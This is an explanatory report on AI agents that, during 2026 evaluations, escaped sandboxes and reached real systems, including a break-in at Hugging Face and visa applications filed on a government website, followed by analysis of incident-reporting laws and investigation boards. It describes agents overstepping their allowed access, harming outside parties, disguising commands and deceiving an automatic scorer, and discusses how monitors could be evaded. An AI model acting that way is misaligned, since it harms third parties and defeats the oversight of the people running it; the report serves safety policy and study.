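Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but a month later it described them as both. Its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It now asks its testing partners to seal their sandboxes and monitor tests as they happen. It also asks them to check that every task can be solved, which directly applies OpenAI's experience.

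Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The article does not give the cause or the date.

Even Anthropic had not applied the lesson to every kind of test. In October the company disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications on a live US government website. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, it found the real one and used it instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the government processed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that 19 of them date from August, after Anthropic had published its account of the July incidents.

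| Accident | When it happened | When the company knew | What let the model reach real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | Unknown software flaws |
| Anthropic's security tests | From April | 24 July | A connection left open by mistake |
| Anthropic's visa applications | May and August | By 9 October | A public website within the model's reach |

A better sandbox would have helped with the first accident, and checking the connection would have prevented the second. Neither would stop an agent that is allowed to use the web from filling in the wrong form. But in all three cases, a model that could not complete its task in the intended way found something real to use instead. Anyone setting up a test, whether it involves hacking or a visa form, could ask what the agent will do if its task is blocked and what it will be able to reach then.

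Anthropic judged the cases in its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) much less serious than the summer's break-ins, which seems right. But it did not always notice such mistakes quickly. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and by Hoefer's account the company did not detect it until late September.

### What a worse accident might look like

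The engineer who studied Davis-Besse asked what the same mistake would have done at full power. OpenAI's records suggest a partial answer to the equivalent question about its agents. On 19 July, its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. At 14:43, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including login details for the tool's sensors. Staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37.

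These agents were trying to get a better test score, and nothing in OpenAI's summary suggests that they tried to copy a model or avoid shutdown. A more capable group trying to avoid shutdown might have used those hours and login details to stop people from monitoring it. OpenAI can prepare for that now by stopping tests sooner and keeping its monitoring separate from the systems it monitors. This part of the lesson should transfer fairly well to models with different aims.

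It is much less certain that OpenAI would notice a worse accident in time. The July agents were easy to notice because they overloaded a service, set off alerts and wrote openly about what they were doing. They tried to deceive the automatic scorer, but OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Monitoring that works well on such agents has not been tested on agents that hide their intentions from people, which are the most likely to cause an unrecoverable failure.

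Fixing the visible problem could make a hidden one harder to find, because a model punished for misconduct in its written reasoning may stop writing it down. Anthropic tries to avoid training on chains of thought for this reason, but found this year that it had done so by accident in some runs. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Developers can lower the risk that it is the last by keeping some monitors entirely out of training, so that no model is rewarded for satisfying them.

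## Incident reporting rules and proposed investigation boards for AI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided what to publish, and METR's researchers saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Governments, researchers and some AI executives now want a more dependable system, in which developers must report accidents and an independent body investigates them. Its purpose would be to keep accidents from recurring, and its supporters usually take aviation as their model.

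### Altman's argument

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a business conference on 15 September 2026 that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology". According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), he named the FAA and the NTSB as examples worth copying, and said companies would learn as much as they could from each accident. He agreed that the world should fear accidents in which people lose control of AI. He said companies should keep safety work and monitoring ahead of what AI models can do, and slow down if they can't.

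There is a good case for reporting and investigating AI incidents. No one can prove that a hazard analysis is complete, so some failures will surprise everyone. AI companies build similar systems in similar ways, so one company's accident is often a warning to the rest. For example, Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI had announced one.

As a made-up example, suppose six companies share an unknown flaw, and each would have one accident before fixing it. There will be six accidents if nobody shares what they learn, but only one if the first company tells the others and they act in time. If each accident had a 1% chance of being irreversible, sharing would lower the chance of an irreversible accident from about 6% to 1%.

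Investigation can't remove the last 1%, because it comes from the first accident. Altman's promise to slow down is meant to address that, but nobody enforces it. When he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace the frontier", the presidential adviser David Sacks replied that they should go ahead and do so, and stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission".

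The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, and can ground it afterwards. If AI companies copied only aviation's accident investigations, they would leave out certification, which comes before the first crash.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar reporting duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

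| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York State | The EU's AI Office |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
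| After what harm | Death, injury or catastrophe, with one exception | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment |

Illinois has passed a law with the same 72-hour limit, also starting in 2027 (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). A voluntary code of practice makes the EU's deadline more precise. For example, it gives companies five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

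Under SB 53, a developer must report four kinds of event:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's files, and a person dies or is injured.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
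- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model acting on its own and a critical failure of controls, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's.

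### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

California officials said the break-in did not meet their reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception clause had much chance of applying. The agents had disguised some commands and tried to fool the automatic scorer. But the clause also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and people could argue indefinitely about whether the break-in created one. New York's law probably would not have required a report either, though it sets a shorter deadline for companies that must report.

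OpenAI notified the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that the break-in caused any of the harms the AI Act lists. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

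The Act is harder to apply to unreleased models because its duties concern models that a company puts on the EU market. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. If all of them had, the company would have had a stronger argument that the duty did not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from tests.

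The EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, but the AI Office can demand information. The office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays Euronews' reporting, says the office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about their break-ins insufficient and asked for more. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

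OpenAI announced its role in the break-in the day after discovering it, well within all these deadlines. But Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. By the end of November, no break-out had clearly met the American threshold.

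European officials have also had to rely on informal contact. In September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with the company.

### Reporting near misses

GovAI's brief, published three days after Altman's speech, makes seven recommendations:

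- Require developers to report near misses.
- Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of serious incidents and serious near misses.
- Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
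- Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two matter most for an unrecoverable failure because they could produce a report before anyone suffers serious harm. They would also cover the stage at which most known break-outs happened.

Three US agencies have since written definitions that a law could use. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security. The definition applies during development and testing, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent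 risk of one.

OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission on 26 May. This already met the federal definition of a control incident, although nobody outside the company is known to have been harmed. If a 72-hour reporting deadline had started that day, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by 29 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The length of a reporting deadline matters more for early warnings than for accidents that are already over. Staff traced the next major alert to the test on 27 June. A 72-hour limit would have required OpenAI to report by 30 June, while California's 15-day limit would have allowed it to wait until 12 July, the day after the break-in began.

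A reporting rule might have helped even though OpenAI's own staff already knew everything a report would have contained. Somebody would have had to decide whether the event was reportable, and that decision would probably have taken the May warning beyond the team that noticed it. A report would also have given other companies a reason to check their own tests two months earlier, if the government had passed the warning on.

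All these deadlines start when a company discovers the incident, so they do nothing about slow detection. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer writes that the company told the police in early October, soon after finding out, and that the police objected to the roughly two-month delay. A 72-hour deadline would have saved at most a few days. It could also reward companies for not searching their records, since they can't report what they haven't found. The deadline would have to come with a duty to preserve and review records.

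### Who would investigate?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and other signatories asked President Trump on 30 July to investigate the Hugging Face break-in with help from independent auditors. In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body modelled on the NTSB. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), the body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. It would open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, and the law would protect some confidential information.

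These powers would have filled gaps in METR's short investigation. An investigator with a subpoena could have asked for the training records and questioned the staff who let the test continue in June. But the board is still only a proposal, and it would investigate after an incident, not approve systems beforehand.

Congress has a more recent precedent than the NTSB in the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022 with government officials and private-sector experts as members. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read US officials' email. But the board had no subpoena power, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were studying Chinese intrusions into American phone networks.

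DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on 18 November that members of both parties had proposed a new board covering cybersecurity and AI. The bill has not become law. A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish than one created by a president's order. It would be much more useful if it could compel evidence, since AI companies hold nearly all the records. On 19 November, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI safety caucus, which plans to arrange briefings after AI security incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

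The White House is building its own reporting system. Its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will design the system through which companies give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The system may therefore depend on companies' goodwill, at least at first.

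### Could any of these prevent serious harm?

A reporting system can act before serious harm only if it receives early warnings and somebody can use them. The designs differ a good deal on this:

| Design | Can it apply before serious harm? | Must companies report near misses? | Can it compel evidence? | Can it halt anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Rarely | No | Mainly through the attorney general | No |
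| EU AI Act | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes, sales of a model in the EU |
| GovAI's recommendations | Yes | Yes | Independent investigations and preserved data | No |
| Federal practices and task force | Yes | No, voluntary | No | No |
| AI version of the NTSB | Depends on the trigger | Not part of the proposal | Yes | No |

The EU has the strongest formal powers. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine its provider and require it to restrict or withdraw the model. But a company can still run a model in its own laboratory after taking it off the market, and most of the July agents ran on a model that was not for sale.

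Officials would struggle to halt an AI accident already under way. On 11 July, agents went from stealing secrets to sharing Hugging Face's login details in 26 minutes. No government office is likely to act that fast, so the company or an automatic system has to stop the test.

An outside body could more realistically control when tests resume. The federal practices advise companies to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents, but let the companies decide when to restart. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. If it had needed an independent inspector's approval, the inspector could have asked why agents kept looking for a way out. The inspector might still have approved the restart, because attempts to reach the internet had just failed and that might have been accepted as proof that the repair worked.

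The power to stop a company until it can explain the latest warning would also help with failures that have never happened before, because inspectors could use it without knowing how the next accident would unfold. The proposals for an AI version of the NTSB would be stronger if they included this power, though companies might then be less candid with inspectors.

### Cost and too many reports

Companies could send so many near-miss reports that nobody would find the important ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, hospital studies found that fewer than 1% of safety events caused serious injury and 82% caused none. The summary also gives an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a company with ten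 harmful incidents a year would have 3,000 near misses to report, or about eight a day.

The NRC handles a similar problem by screening out most of the event reports it receives, but its analysts have models of how each plant could reach core damage, and no such model exists for AI. The three federal agencies have left severity scores for control incidents to future work. According to Singer and colleagues, California also still has to decide how to sort incident reports. Without a way to sort them, reports may pile up unused, as the FAA's records of close encounters near Washington did.

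A mandatory system can also miss most of the incidents it is meant to collect. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the cases in which Medicare patients were harmed. In most of the missing cases, staff had not thought they had to report the event. This is a good argument for including short lists of concrete examples in the rules, because staff can recognise "an agent reached the internet without permission" much more easily than a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

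### Confidentiality and blame

A frank report on an AI break-out explains which safeguards failed, which could help attackers. It may also contain trade secrets. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish anonymized summaries from 2027. This is sensible, but so few companies build frontier models that readers may often guess which one is involved. Removing enough detail to prevent this might leave a summary that doesn't help anyone fix the fault.

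Fear of blame is probably a bigger obstacle. Hoefer points out that a report stating what engineers knew, and when, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another safety team. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

Aviation has used national incident reporting for half a century. Six weeks before a TWA aircraft crashed into a Virginia hillside in 1974, a United Airlines crew made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines. The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year.

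NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents, so it encourages people to report near misses without excusing those who cause a crash.

The Trump administration seems to be considering broader protection for AI incident reports. In mid-November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (2026), an article on a software company's website. If that protection covers accidents as well as near misses, it will go further than aviation's. It might bring in more reports, but it would also reduce the penalty for letting an accident happen. For failures that cannot be undone,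 early reports are the ones that justify reducing penalties.

### Incidents outside the largest companies

Even a perfect reporting duty on frontier developers would miss accidents with models that anyone can download. The developer of such a model may never learn what somebody else's copy has done. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) were more worried by a University of Toronto experiment in June than by the Hugging Face break-in. The experiment showed that openly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

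Dixon and Frase (2024) favour combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. California's system accepts reports from the public, although its high threshold still applies. Victims are well placed to report an attack, but they may not know that an AI agent carried it out. By the time they notice the attack, a worm could also have spread to other people's machines.
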